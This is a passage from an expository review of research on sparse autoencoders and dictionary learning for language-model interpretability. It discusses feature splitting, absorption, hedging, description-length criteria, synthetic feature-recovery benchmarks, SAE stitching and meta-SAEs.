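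Dorrell's results are more general because they require no assumption about how the data arose. They concern *dictionary learning*, the problem that a sparse autoencoder approximately solves. Dictionary learning uses the same loss but has no encoder, so each latent can take whatever non-negative value is best on each token. Dorrell asks what must be true of a dictionary if no small change to it would lower the loss.

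One condition relates pairs of latents. Let θ be the angle between the directions of latents *d* and *k*, let $z_k^{[i]}$ be how strongly *k* fires on token *i*, and let $\langle z_k\rangle$ be its average over all tokens. At an optimum,

$$1-\cos\theta \;\in\; \mathrm{conv}\left\{\frac{z_k^{[i]}}{\langle z_k\rangle} \;:\; z_d^{[i]}=0\right\}$$

The set on the right contains the values of *k*, relative to its average, on the tokens where *d* is off. "Conv" stands for *convex hull*, the smallest region without dents that contains a set of points. For a single pair of latents, the hull is the interval from the lowest value to the highest. The full condition treats all the other latents at once, so the cosines form a list of numbers and the hull is a region in a space with one dimension per latent.

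A parent latent might fire on all dogs and its child only on labradors. Wherever the dog latent is off, the labrador latent is off too, so the interval shrinks to the point 0. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a "dog" latent and a separate "labrador" latent nested inside it.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose the activation for a labrador is a "dog" direction **p** plus a "labrador" direction **q**, at right angles and both of length one. The two latents together cost 2. Tilt the labrador latent slightly towards **p**, so that it supplies a fraction ε of the dog component, and the dog latent only has to supply the rest. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the cost on a labrador is now

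$$(1-\varepsilon)+\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}\;\approx\; 2-\varepsilon+\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2$$

At ε = 0.1 this is about 1.90. The reduction is proportional to ε and the increase only to ε², so a small enough tilt always lowers the total.

The result would be different if the second latent stood for "sleeping". Cats sleep too, so tilting that latent toward "dog" would add some "dog" to every sleeping cat, and the dog latent couldn't cancel it because its activation can't be negative. When the penalty is small, that error soon outweighs the reduction in penalty, so the tilt stays slight. An optimal dictionary can therefore contain both "dog" and "sleeping".

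Splitting solves the problem of nested latents by replacing the parent with latents that never fire together. Dorrell shows that mutually exclusive categories at right angles are stable as long as some tokens belong to none of them. Absorption, where the parent survives but stops firing on labradors, solves the problem in much the same way. If a narrow dictionary has room only for "dog" and the labrador direction stays in the reconstruction error, the optimal dog latent leans towards that direction. General latents in narrow dictionaries are therefore slightly mixed with the directions of their own special cases.

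The wider dictionaries would therefore lack a general base64 latent whether or not the network represents base64 in general, so the lack of one isn't evidence that the network doesn't. It seems natural for a network to represent both base64 in general and base64 that encodes plain text. Dorrell thinks it unlikely that splitting shows networks don't encode hierarchies.

Dorrell also checked a real sparse autoencoder, trained on a middle layer of the language model GPT-2 small. About 14 million pairs of latents all met the condition on the kind of text used for training, though some broke it on text in other languages and on code. This is fairly weak confirmation, because a single token on which the child fires without the parent can be enough to meet the condition. The result about parents and children therefore applies to strict hierarchies, and is much less likely to affect a latent that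 is only usually accompanied by another.

### A very wide dictionary

"Blue" and "square" are not nested, and they meet the condition when checked in pairs. The six-latent dictionary still scores worse on the training objective than the nine-latent one, because the condition only covers small changes to the latents already in use. Dorrell treats the addition of new latents separately and asks whether splitting would go on forever if the dictionary's width were unlimited.

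In general, splitting would continue until every activation had its own latent. If two latents fire on an activation, a new latent pointing straight at that activation could reconstruct it alone with a lower sparsity penalty, by the same argument about vector lengths. Repeating this for every activation gives a dictionary with one latent per data point, which is an optimal solution when width is unlimited but gives no more insight than the raw data.

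Activations can share a latent if they lie on the same *ray*, a half-line that starts from the dictionary's offset. The narrowest dictionary that reaches the best possible loss therefore needs one latent for each ray that contains data. If the data vary along a single line, there are at most two rays, one on each side of the offset, and Dorrell proves that using more than two latents does not improve the loss. When Dorrell optimised ten latents on such data, only two ended up active. A 30-latent dictionary trained on points arranged in a cross used four.

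So widening a dictionary doesn't always cause splitting. If a layer's activations lay on a few thousand rays, a wide dictionary would find those rays and split no further, much as the finite-set reading predicts. But superposition makes that unlikely. The six features of the coloured shapes already need nine rays, one for each combination. If the colours could also vary in intensity, every ratio of blueness to squareness would be another ray, so there would be no limit to the number of rays.

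Nobody can train a dictionary anywhere near this limit. Dorrell proves that training can't get stuck in a merely local optimum when the number of latents is about half the square of the number of activations, which is roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ latents for the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used. A real encoder also generally can't pick out a single ray, because each latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, usually including some neighbours of the activation it is meant for.

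The limit also changes when the penalty is not vanishingly small. Dorrell writes the penalty as 2λ, so this λ is half the one in the earlier formula. A locally optimal dictionary is the best of any width if it satisfies

$$\max_i \lVert \mathbf{x}^{[i]}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{[i]} \rVert_2 \le \lambda$$

Adding latents cannot lower the training loss once every reconstruction is within λ of its target. Activations within λ of the offset need no latent.

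This sounds like a natural place for splitting to stop, but it is a less generous exemption than it looks. Suppose an activation lies at distance *r* from the offset and shares a latent whose direction is off by a small angle δ. Giving the activation a latent of its own lowers its loss by approximately

$$r\,(r-\lambda)\,\delta^2$$

This is positive for any activation more than λ from the offset, however small the angle. The penalty cancels the gain for activations close to the offset, but it doesn't merge neighbouring directions, so a little noise in the directions is enough for splitting to keep lowering the loss.

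Under the same formula, a dictionary with a limited number of latents gains most by separating activations that are common, large and far apart in angle, and makes fine distinctions only as it grows. The first splits are thus more likely than the last to reflect sizeable structure. This order would also produce the pattern that Peng and colleagues describe, in which wider dictionaries pick up common features first, whether or not there is a fixed list of features to find.

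Dorrell's test also explains the earlier examples. With the coloured shapes, each active latent falls short by λ, so two at right angles leave a reconstruction error of √2 λ and the six-latent dictionary fails the test. The composed dictionary's error is exactly λ, so it passes. With the two clusters, the natural dictionary leaves an error of about 10 on a typical point, so λ would have to be at least 10 in Dorrell's units, or 20 in the units of that experiment. The two good latents had practically stopped firing by 7, so any penalty strong enough to prevent further latents would also silence those two.

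### Counting bits

Since sparsity never gives a reason to stop, one could judge dictionaries by another standard. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use the *minimum description length* principle from statistics, on which the best explanation of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to transmit. Imagine sending a network's activations to a friend who already has the dictionary. For each token, one has to send which latents are active and how strongly. If there are *m* latents and each strength takes *B* bits, this costs at most about

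$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 m)$$

A wider dictionary usually has a smaller L0 at the same accuracy, but it takes more bits to identify each active latent. At some width, the increase in bits per latent should outweigh the reduction in L0.

They apply the formula to an existing autoencoder for GPT-2, with 25,000 latents of which 65 are active on an average token. At 7 bits per strength, it needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 raw numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. For a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, they report 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied by 7 where the formula adds 7, which would give about 2,006. The ordinary autoencoder still needs the fewest bits, although they acknowledge that the comparison favors it, because it reconstructs only 93% of the variance and the other two methods are exact.

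A more convincing demonstration uses images of handwritten digits. The group trained autoencoders of various widths and sparsities, all with the same reconstruction error, and compared their description lengths. The autoencoder with the shortest description length had latents that looked like pen strokes that many digits could share. The latents of wider, sparser autoencoders resembled whole digits from the data set, and those of denser ones looked like small dots.

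Their toy case of splitting shows where the boundary falls. Two properties, A and B, are each either present or absent. One dictionary has a latent for each, and another has three latents that never fire together, for "A only", "B only" and "A and B". The three-latent dictionary always has the lower L0, because it uses one latent where the other uses two. Its description length is another matter. A latent that fires with probability *p* takes

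$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per token on average. Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. Two latents then need 2*H*(0.1), or 0.938 bits. If A and B are independent, they coincide on 1% of tokens, and three latents need 0.954 bits, so splitting is wasteful. If they coincide on 5% of tokens, three latents need only 0.859, and splitting is worthwhile. The break-even point is at roughly 2.5%, when a quarter of the tokens with A also have B.

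This rule makes sense for a code, but it is hard to read as a rule about the network, because whether "A and B" should get a latent depends on how often A and B coincide in the text researchers feed in. Different text could reverse the answer even if the network's weights stayed the same.

The criterion doesn't reliably recover the true features either. In the coloured shapes example, suppose every token is a shape and all nine combinations are equally common. The six atomic latents each fire a third of the time and need 6*H*(1/3), or 5.5 bits. The nine composed latents need 9*H*(1/9), or 4.5, so the composed dictionary again gives the shorter description. This happens because the code sends each latent's state separately and repeatedly uses bits to encode facts such as a blue shape not being red. A more efficient code would need log₂ 9, about 3.2 bits, for either dictionary. The six-latent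 dictionary would then give the shorter total description, but only because the dictionary itself takes fewer bits to send. Ayonrinde and colleagues ignore those bits because they become negligible with enough data. The choice of code therefore also affects which features end up on the list.

The group's treatment of hierarchies is another example. One can first encode whether a token concerns animals, and encode whether it concerns birds only if the first answer was yes. If 10% of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds, this takes 0.569 bits per token, against 0.573 for separate "bird" and "other animal" latents. The gain is tiny in this case, but the nested code is never longer, whereas the usual sparsity penalty rules out nested latents altogether. Code length and sparsity are both reasonable standards for a good dictionary, but they give different answers on whether it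 may contain both a parent latent and its child.

Bricken and colleagues had already tried an information-based measure and found it unsatisfactory. Total information didn't generally track how interpretable the latents seemed, and dictionaries with hundreds of active latents could score better than sparser ones if their reconstruction error was low. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid that problem by comparing only dictionaries with equal error. But they searched for the best width only on digits, and for a language model they compared just the three codes above.

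### Real and spurious splits

These results mean that splitting alone is very poor evidence about a network. Splitting lowers the loss when the true features are the parts, as with the coloured shapes, where the wider dictionary fails to recover the correct list of features. It also lowers the loss when only noise is left to describe. It would lower the loss just as much if the blurring hypothesis were right and the network really had a separate feature for each finer case.

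Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on a scale from the claim that it is present in the activations to the claim that it explains the network's computation. They warn that an autoencoder can do well on the usual evaluations even when it splits one of the network's features into several latents. To support a claim further up the scale, researchers have to change something inside the network and measure the effect.

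Editing is one such check, and it distinguishes between dictionaries that the loss does not. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* considers a task in which GPT-2 reads a sentence with two names, one of them repeated, and must predict the other. With 216 names, there are about 93,000 combinations of the two names and their order. A dictionary could have one latent per name in each role, plus two for the order. It could add latents for male and female names, or use latents for overlapping pairs of names. All three would let a researcher swap one name by changing a few latents, though the latents themselves may look quite different. A dictionary with one latent for each of the 93,000 combinations would be the sparsest, but it would be useless for editing, because changing one name would mean replacing the whole description. The trained autoencoders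 most resembled the dictionary with overlapping groups of names.

Several lists serve the same purpose about equally well, which gives some support to a modest form of the interest-relative reading. But not every list works. The fully composed list fails because names and order vary independently in the sentences, which doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

The two hypotheses about true features also predict different results for interventions. If a latent for "the" in physics is composed, its effect on the output should equal the effect of "the" plus the effect of physics, at least where the network's later steps are close to linear. If the network has a separate feature for the combination, the latent's effect should differ from that sum. The base64 digit latent could be composed, because a general feature for "this token is a digit" would lower the odds of another digit in any text. The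 latent for base64 that encodes plain text is harder to explain as a composition, since that property hardly makes sense outside an encoded string, so it is the better candidate for a distinction present in the network itself.

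## Experiments in which the true features are known

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so experimenters who want to check a dictionary against known features have to use synthetic activations. They usually pick a set of random directions to serve as the features. To make each sample, they choose a few features at random, give each one a strength and add them together. They then train a dictionary on the sums alone and compare its latents with the features they picked.

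The comparison needs a rule for when a latent matches a feature. Most rules use the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Some studies set a threshold, such as 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) or 0.95 (about 18 degrees). Others pair latents with features one to one and report the average cosine. Shi and colleagues point out that the percentage of features recovered depends on this choice. Middling cosines are weak evidence of a match, because in 64 dimensions a random direction has a cosine of roughly 0.35 with the nearest of 256 other random directions.

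### Dictionaries as wide as the list

Features should be easiest to recover when the dictionary has exactly one latent for each. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per sample. They trained four autoencoder designs, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the true average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) that the wrong L0 can by itself stop a dictionary from separating features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues counted a feature as recovered if any latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

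When all the features were equally common, *TopK* recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none. One of those three matched 3 features out of 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which many researchers would call a reasonable reconstruction. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents on every sample, while the other designs let the number vary. The group thinks this stricter rule leaves training fewer ways to rebuild the activations from the wrong directions.

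They then made some features much rarer than others, as one would expect in a language model. The most common fired on about one sample in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. TopK now recovered 43% of the features and the other designs 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This is unsurprising, because the most common 8% of features account for more than half of all firings and the rarer half for less than 1%, so ignoring the rare features barely increases the loss. Peng and colleagues' observation that dictionaries find common features first therefore holds when there is a fixed list, but a dictionary can miss most of that list even when it has room for all of it.

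Having 20 features active in 100 dimensions makes this a harsh test. By comparison, the dictionaries that the same group trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, had between 80 and 320 latents active in 2,304 dimensions. The test is lenient in another way, because the planted features fired independently and the group expects correlations to make recovery harder. Recovery does get easier when fewer features are active. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) used a different training algorithm on 4,096 features in 128 dimensions, with only three active at a time, and recovered nearly all of them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly concludes from theory and simulation that full recovery generally fails unless the features are extremely sparse.

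### The diffuse phase

Lionel Levine's research agenda on superposition includes the open problem of when a trained dictionary recovers planted features and when it merges them. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) ran part of the experiment Levine specified and found neither outcome. The synthetic data combined 256 random features in 64 dimensions. Each feature fired on one sample in 32, so about eight were active at a time, with strengths between 1 and 2. In most versions, some or all of the features formed parent-child pairs, where the child could fire only when its parent did.

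Plascencia used the same basic design as Bricken and colleagues and trained it from 20 random starts at each of ten settings, nine with 256 latents and one with 512. Plascencia counted the features as recovered if each of the 256 had its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95, and counted a latent as a merge if it was close to a mixture of two features but not to either one alone, much like the composed latents for coloured shapes.

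None of the 200 dictionaries recovered the full list of true features, and none contained a merge. A feature had its own latent in only 215 of 51,200 possible cases. Yet the reconstructions were nearly perfect, with an average squared error of around a thousandth of the activations' squared length or less. The typical feature's best latent had a cosine with it of between 0.47 and 0.73, better than chance but far from a match.

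Plascencia calls this the *diffuse phase*. The latents jointly reconstruct the activations, but hardly any of them aligns with a true feature. At every setting, more than 64 latents were active on an average sample, which is enough to reconstruct almost any activation in a 64-dimensional space. The count includes latents that fire as weakly as 10⁻⁸, so it may overstate how many contributed meaningfully to the reconstruction.

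Doubling the length of training at one setting changed almost nothing. Plascencia also ran 3,300 fits with a more common training method, covering every combination of settings in the original problem, including dictionaries of 128 latents, and again found no recoveries and no merges. These results come from a single design and a single draw of random features. All the penalties were small compared with the features' strengths, so a much stronger one might behave differently, though the match with the true features had already begun to worsen at the strongest penalty tested.

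The absence of merges matters for the mathematics of splitting because, for one parent and one child, the dictionary with the lowest possible loss provably contains a merged latent. Dorrell's theorems also describe optimal dictionaries, and training may not reach an optimum. The encoder may be part of the reason, because it has to choose the latents for each activation in a single step. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) kept a dictionary fixed and solved separately for the latents' strengths on each synthetic sample, which recovered the planted strengths more accurately.

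### Extra latents

In Plascencia's experiment, doubling the dictionary width from 256 to 512 raised the share of planted features with a matching latent from 0.1% to 3.6%, so even dictionaries with latents to spare missed most of a finite list of features. Only the wider dictionaries split features, which happened in 5 of 20 runs. In those runs, at least two latents had a cosine of 0.95 or more with the same feature. Each planted feature is a single direction that contains no finer features, so these splits were near-duplicates. Someone who saw them in a language model might easily have looked for a difference in meaning.

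*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes a test in which widening a dictionary eventually stopped producing new features. Small networks with 64 neurons were trained on three tasks, each of which was to say whether a string of four bits contained an odd number of ones. This limits how many meaningful features a network could need. The dictionaries ranged from half as many latents as neurons to 16 times as many. With a moderate sparsity penalty, the estimated number of features levelled off as the dictionaries grew. With a weak penalty, it kept rising at every width tested, and with a very strong penalty, the features vanished.

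This is encouraging for the finite-set reading, since it shows that a plateau can appear when there are true features to find. It is less useful for a language model, where the true features are unknown. If the count keeps rising there, the penalty may be too weak or the model may have more features, and the count alone can't distinguish these. The paper acknowledges that absolute counts depend on how the dictionary is set up, and relies only on comparisons between networks analysed in the same way.

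### Feature hedging

Dictionaries for language models are probably too narrow to contain every feature, if the models have a definite list of features at all. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso show in *Feature Hedging* (2025) that a narrow dictionary often represents features inaccurately as well as leaving some out.

Their simplest experiment has two features at right angles and a dictionary with a single latent. When the features fired independently, the latent matched the more common feature exactly. When the second feature fired only alongside the first, the latent pointed partly towards the second. The same happened when the two were merely correlated, unless the sparsity penalty was strong. When they were anti-correlated, the latent included a negative component of the second feature. The group calls this mixing *feature hedging*. With two latents, the dictionary recovered both features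 in the correlated and anti-correlated cases, so the hedging came from having too few latents.

Hedging follows from squaring the error. Suppose a parent feature fires alone with probability $p_a$ and together with its child with probability $p_b$, always at strength 1. Let θ be the angle by which the latent leans from the parent towards the child. If the latent fires at its best strength, the expected squared error is

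$$p_a\sin^2\theta + p_b\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

The first term is the error when the parent is alone, and the second is the error when both features are present. The total is smallest when

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2p_b}{p_a}$$

which is a rearrangement of a solution in the forum post that preceded the paper, also titled *Feature Hedging*. In the experiment, the parent fired alone on 20% of samples and with its child on 5%. The best angle is then about 13 degrees, and the latent contains roughly a quarter as much of the child as of the parent, which is what training produced. If the parent fired alone on 10% of samples and with its child on 30%, the angle would be 40 degrees, almost halfway to the child. It is zero only if the child never fires. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in the nested case, because leaning towards the child doesn't make the latent fire any more often.

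Dorrell's mathematics already implied that a "dog" latent in a narrow dictionary leans towards labradors, and the experiments extend this to features that are merely correlated. These results make it hard to see a narrow dictionary as a coarse view that is right about dogs and leaves out breeds, because anyone who used the "dog" latent to steer a model towards dogs would also steer it a little towards labradors. Anti-correlated features are a worse problem, since no summary of "dog" ought to include "minus cat". A perspectival realist can accept that every dictionary is partial, but has to add that a dictionary can also misrepresent the features it does include.

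To look for hedging in a real model, Chanin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, then added 64 latents to each and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the directions that the new latents take over, rather than stay where they were. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, minus the movement along random directions. The shift was by far the largest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536. In one case, a new latent came to track style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost the most of that direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking to style sheets.

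The evidence from Gemma is indirect, and it doesn't follow that one should always use the widest dictionary available. If features are nested, widening the dictionary reduces one distortion, hedging, but increases another, absorption.

### Reconstruction and recovery

Two-feature experiments may be too simple to tell us much about language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. About 34 are active on a sample, and their frequencies fall off steeply, much as word frequencies do. Many of the features form trees, such as an animal feature with mutually exclusive children for dogs and birds, and weaker correlations run throughout. The standard test trains dictionaries of 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the features. It pairs latents with features one to one and averages the cosines of the pairs.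 It also scores each latent as a detector of its feature with *F1*, which is 1 only if the latent fires exactly when the feature is active.

Matching pursuit dictionaries, which pick latents one at a time to fit whatever the earlier ones left over, explained the most variance but scored poorly on both measures of recovery. When the experimenters packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these dictionaries' reconstructions improved while their recovery got worse, because they were exploiting accidental overlaps between features. *Matryoshka* dictionaries, in which smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one must each rebuild the activation alone, had the best recovery but poor reconstructions. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, whereas simple classifiers trained on labelled examples of the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The information was therefore available in the activations,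 although the classifiers had the advantage of labels.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same benchmark and got a somewhat different result. With 20 latents active, the designs ranked in the same order by variance explained as by recovery, with Matryoshka last on both. The two groups trained and scored their dictionaries differently, which may explain the disagreement. Reconstruction may therefore be somewhat useful for comparing similar designs. High variance explained still doesn't guarantee recovery, since one design explained 80% of the variance while the cosine between a feature and its best-matching latent averaged only 0.32.

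### What a planted list assumes

All of these experiments assume the finite-set reading. The experimenters choose how many features the generator has, and their choice of features determines which latents count as wrong. The experiments can therefore show whether a tool would find a finite set of features if there were one, but not whether a language model has one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a minimum standard, because a method that fails when features are directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. This seems right. They also make the stronger claim that the bottleneck is the autoencoders and not the assumption that features are directions. Their results show that autoencoders would fail even if that assumption were true of language models, but the assumption could also be false.

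Success on synthetic data doesn't reliably transfer to real activations either. On Gemma's activations, TopK lost the advantage it had in Korznikov and colleagues' first experiment and did little better than versions of itself with some parts frozen at random values.

The failures in these experiments are more informative about the splitting argument than the successes. Dictionaries often fail to recover a list of features that is known to exist, and they can split a feature that has no parts, so a disagreement between two dictionaries is weak evidence against a definite list. These failures don't directly support the finite-set reading either, because they might also occur in a network without such a list.

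The benchmark reproduces several results already seen in language models, including the mismatch between reconstruction and the quality of latents. This doesn't establish that the models resemble the generator. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features to plant or how strongly to correlate them, and that some features may not be single directions at all. They suggest building generators on rival assumptions, such as features that vary continuously, and checking which one makes autoencoders behave most as they do on a real model. That comparison couldn't settle the question if several generators fit equally well, but researchers could at least test a generator without a finite list of features against the others.

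## Dictionaries of different widths trained on the same language model

Researchers can't check a real language model's dictionary against a list of planted features, so they compare dictionaries with each other. They train several dictionaries of different widths on the same layer and look for latents in a wide one that correspond to latents in a narrow one. Some are almost identical in both. Others are new, or are pieces of a latent that has split. The finite-set reading easily explains the latents that stay the same and the new ones, since a wider dictionary should contain the narrower one's latents and more, but it doesn't explain the split ones as easily.

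### San Francisco and earthquakes

The best-known examples date from 2024, when Anthropic trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized commercial model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes three of them, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, all trained on activations from halfway through the model. The smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven, each more specific than the original. In the largest dictionary, the latents closest in direction to the Golden Gate Bridge latent included ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio.

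The same part of the two larger dictionaries also contained a group of latents about earthquakes. The smallest dictionary had no similar latents there, and its nearest ones seemed unrelated.

The earthquake latents fit the finite-set reading, because a dictionary too narrow for the whole set should lack some features entirely, especially those for rarer concepts. The San Francisco latents favour neither reading, because the training objective should produce the same pattern whether the network has eleven San Francisco features or one general feature that the dictionary combined with ten or so others. Both examples come from researchers browsing a few neighbourhoods in very large dictionaries, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

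### SAE stitching

Leask and colleagues used a procedure they call *SAE stitching* instead of browsing. They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small, all with the same sparsity penalty. The narrowest had 768 latents, and each one after that had twice as many as the one before, up to 98,304.

Stitching works because a reconstruction is a sum of the active latents' contributions. A researcher can therefore add the contribution of a latent from the wide dictionary to the narrow dictionary's sum. If the latent captures something the narrow dictionary missed, the reconstruction error falls, and the group calls the latent *novel*. If the narrow dictionary already has a similar latent, the sum includes the same contribution twice and the error rises. The group calls this kind a *reconstruction latent*.

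Testing every combination of latents would take far too much computation, so the group instead found, for each latent in the wide dictionary, the highest cosine similarity between its direction and any direction in the narrow one. They classed a latent as novel if this similarity was below 0.7, because latents below that threshold mostly reduced the error when added, while those above it mostly increased it. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second dictionary (43%) were novel relative to the first. Two dictionaries of equal width matched on 94% of their latents, so chance differences between training runs account for few of the novel latents.

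One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest counterparts in the narrow dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Where this latent is inactive, the narrow dictionary's error is 2.70 and the wide one's is 2.23. Where it is active, the errors are 3.29 and 2.52, so the gap grows from about 0.5 to about 0.8. The average over all 657 novel latents shows a similar pattern.

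Stitching can also convert the narrow dictionary into the wide one step by step:

1. Add the novel latents one at a time. The error falls and L0 rises, because there are more latents to fire.
2. Link each remaining latent in the wide dictionary to every latent in the narrow one with which it has a cosine above 0.7. Latents joined by links, directly or through others, form a group.
3. In each group, remove the narrow dictionary's latents and insert the wide dictionary's. L0 usually falls, because the wide dictionary represents similar information with fewer active latents.

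Adding every novel latent from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one cut the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%, about half the difference between the two dictionaries' errors. The swaps must account for the rest, because completing them produces the 1,536-latent dictionary. Yet the paper reports in one place that swaps reduce the error on average and in another that they generally increase it. The plot behind the second statement omits outliers, so perhaps most swaps increase the error slightly and a few reduce it a lot.

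The table below gives the results for all eight dictionaries. "Loss recovered" is the share of the model's predictive performance that remains when the reconstruction replaces the activation, where 0 is the score for replacing the activation with zeros.

| Width | L0 | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 94.2% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
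| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The first doubling cuts the error by 18% and the last by 6%. L0 settles at about 43, presumably because the novel latents raise it and the swaps lower it by similar amounts. A finite-set theorist can take the falling error as a sign that the wider dictionaries are still finding features. Dorrell's analysis suggests that the error would also keep falling if they were only making finer distinctions among the same activations, so the totals don't support one reading over the other.

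Leask and colleagues correctly conclude from the counts of novel latents that smaller dictionaries are incomplete, but someone who holds the finite-set reading would have expected that. If the second dictionary had kept all 768 latents of the first and added 768 more from the same fixed list, 768 of its latents would have been novel. Only 657 were, so the other 879 each matched one of the first dictionary's 768, and at least 111 of them must share a partner with another latent. Even this first doubling therefore produced some overlap that simply lengthening the list would not. Some latents in the wide dictionary also matched several in the narrow one, as one would expect if "blue" and "square" had merged into "blue square".

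### Where to draw the line

The division into novel and reconstruction latents depends on the threshold, because the similarities don't fall into two separate groups. Many latents in the 1,536-latent dictionary have a very close match in the 768-latent one, but the rest spread out in a long tail, so a different threshold would have given a different count. Gemma 2 2B also needed a different threshold, since latents there stopped being useful additions at a cosine of about 0.4. The threshold is a reasonable way to predict whether adding a latent will reduce the error, but a much weaker basis for saying whether two latents capture the same feature.

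The coloured shapes show how the rule could misclassify a latent. A latent for blue squares has a cosine of 1/√2, about 0.71, with a "blue" latent, so it barely counts as a reconstruction latent. If the shapes also vary in size, a latent for small blue squares has a cosine of only 1/√3, about 0.58, with each of its parts. The rule would class it as novel, although the narrow dictionary already has all three parts. This probably isn't typical in GPT-2, because adding a latent made entirely of existing ones should increase the error, and most latents below the threshold reduced it.

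The cosine between two latents' directions also doesn't measure when the latents fire. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that even when two dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, a latent from one and a latent from the other can have the same direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire in proportion. If a latent splits into four equally active latents that keep its direction, each has a cosine of 1 with the original but a similarity of only 0.5 in firing pattern, on a scale where 1 means that two latents fire in exact proportion. In GPT-2, however, Leask and colleagues found that the two measures agreed well for cosines above 0.5. Neither measure establishes whether two latents do the same thing, because later layers may respond identically to two perpendicular directions.

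Suvorikova and colleagues propose measuring the degree of match between latents instead of setting a threshold. They weight each latent by how strongly it fires on average, then redistribute one dictionary's weights over the other's latents so that weight moves between latents with firing patterns as similar as possible overall. In a small model trained on children's stories, they compared two latents from different dictionaries that both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost 99% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's weight. Whether the two count as the same latent therefore depends on which dictionary one starts from. The dictionaries differed in their random starting points, not their widths, but a partial split would look much the same.

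Even if sameness comes in degrees, the network could still have a definite list of features. Plascencia's synthetic data had such a list, yet the typical feature's best latent was only a partial match. Imperfect dictionaries produce intermediate similarities whether or not there is a list to find, so the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't favour the interest-relative reading over the finite-set one.

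### Meta-SAEs

A list of canonical units would have to be complete and contain only units that don't divide further. Stitching shows that the narrower dictionaries aren't complete. To test whether latents divide further, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, a *meta-SAE*, on the directions of the 49,152 latents in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. It was trained to reconstruct each direction from about four *meta-latents* out of 2,304.

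For example, the latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

The meta-SAE explained about 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. Four directions picked from 2,304 random ones would explain only about 5% of another random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the latents' directions clearly have a lot in common. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar width. When the group replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar one from such a dictionary, the meta-SAE's reconstructions were only slightly worse. Latents in wide dictionaries therefore seem to be partly combinations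 of latents found in narrower ones.

The group also tested whether the decompositions made sense. A language model wrote descriptions of the latents and meta-latents. It then read the descriptions of the meta-latents that made up one latent and tried to pick that latent from a list of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. This shows that the meta-latents capture some of each latent's meaning, but not that they capture all of it. The other four options were random, so "scientist" and "German" would usually be enough to pick out Einstein.

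The meta-latents for "Einstein" wouldn't be enough to identify him, since most of them would also fit Manfred Eigen, a German chemist who won the Nobel Prize. A model that writes "relativity" after one name and not the other needs something that distinguishes them, which may be in the 45% of the variance that the meta-latents leave unexplained. A meta-SAE uses only the dictionary's directions, so it can't show whether later layers use "Einstein" as a unit or respond separately to "scientist" and "German". Testing that would require interventions on the model.

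The meta-SAE results thus do little to settle the dispute between composition and blurring. If the network has an Einstein feature whose direction is close to those of its features for scientists and Germans, a meta-SAE will decompose it in the same way as a composed latent. The finite-set reading is compatible with both possibilities because it doesn't specify whether Einstein is in the set. There is no special reason to think meta-latents are in the set either, because a meta-SAE is also a sparse autoencoder whose width someone chose. With 49,152 meta-latents, it could give every latent its own meta-latent.

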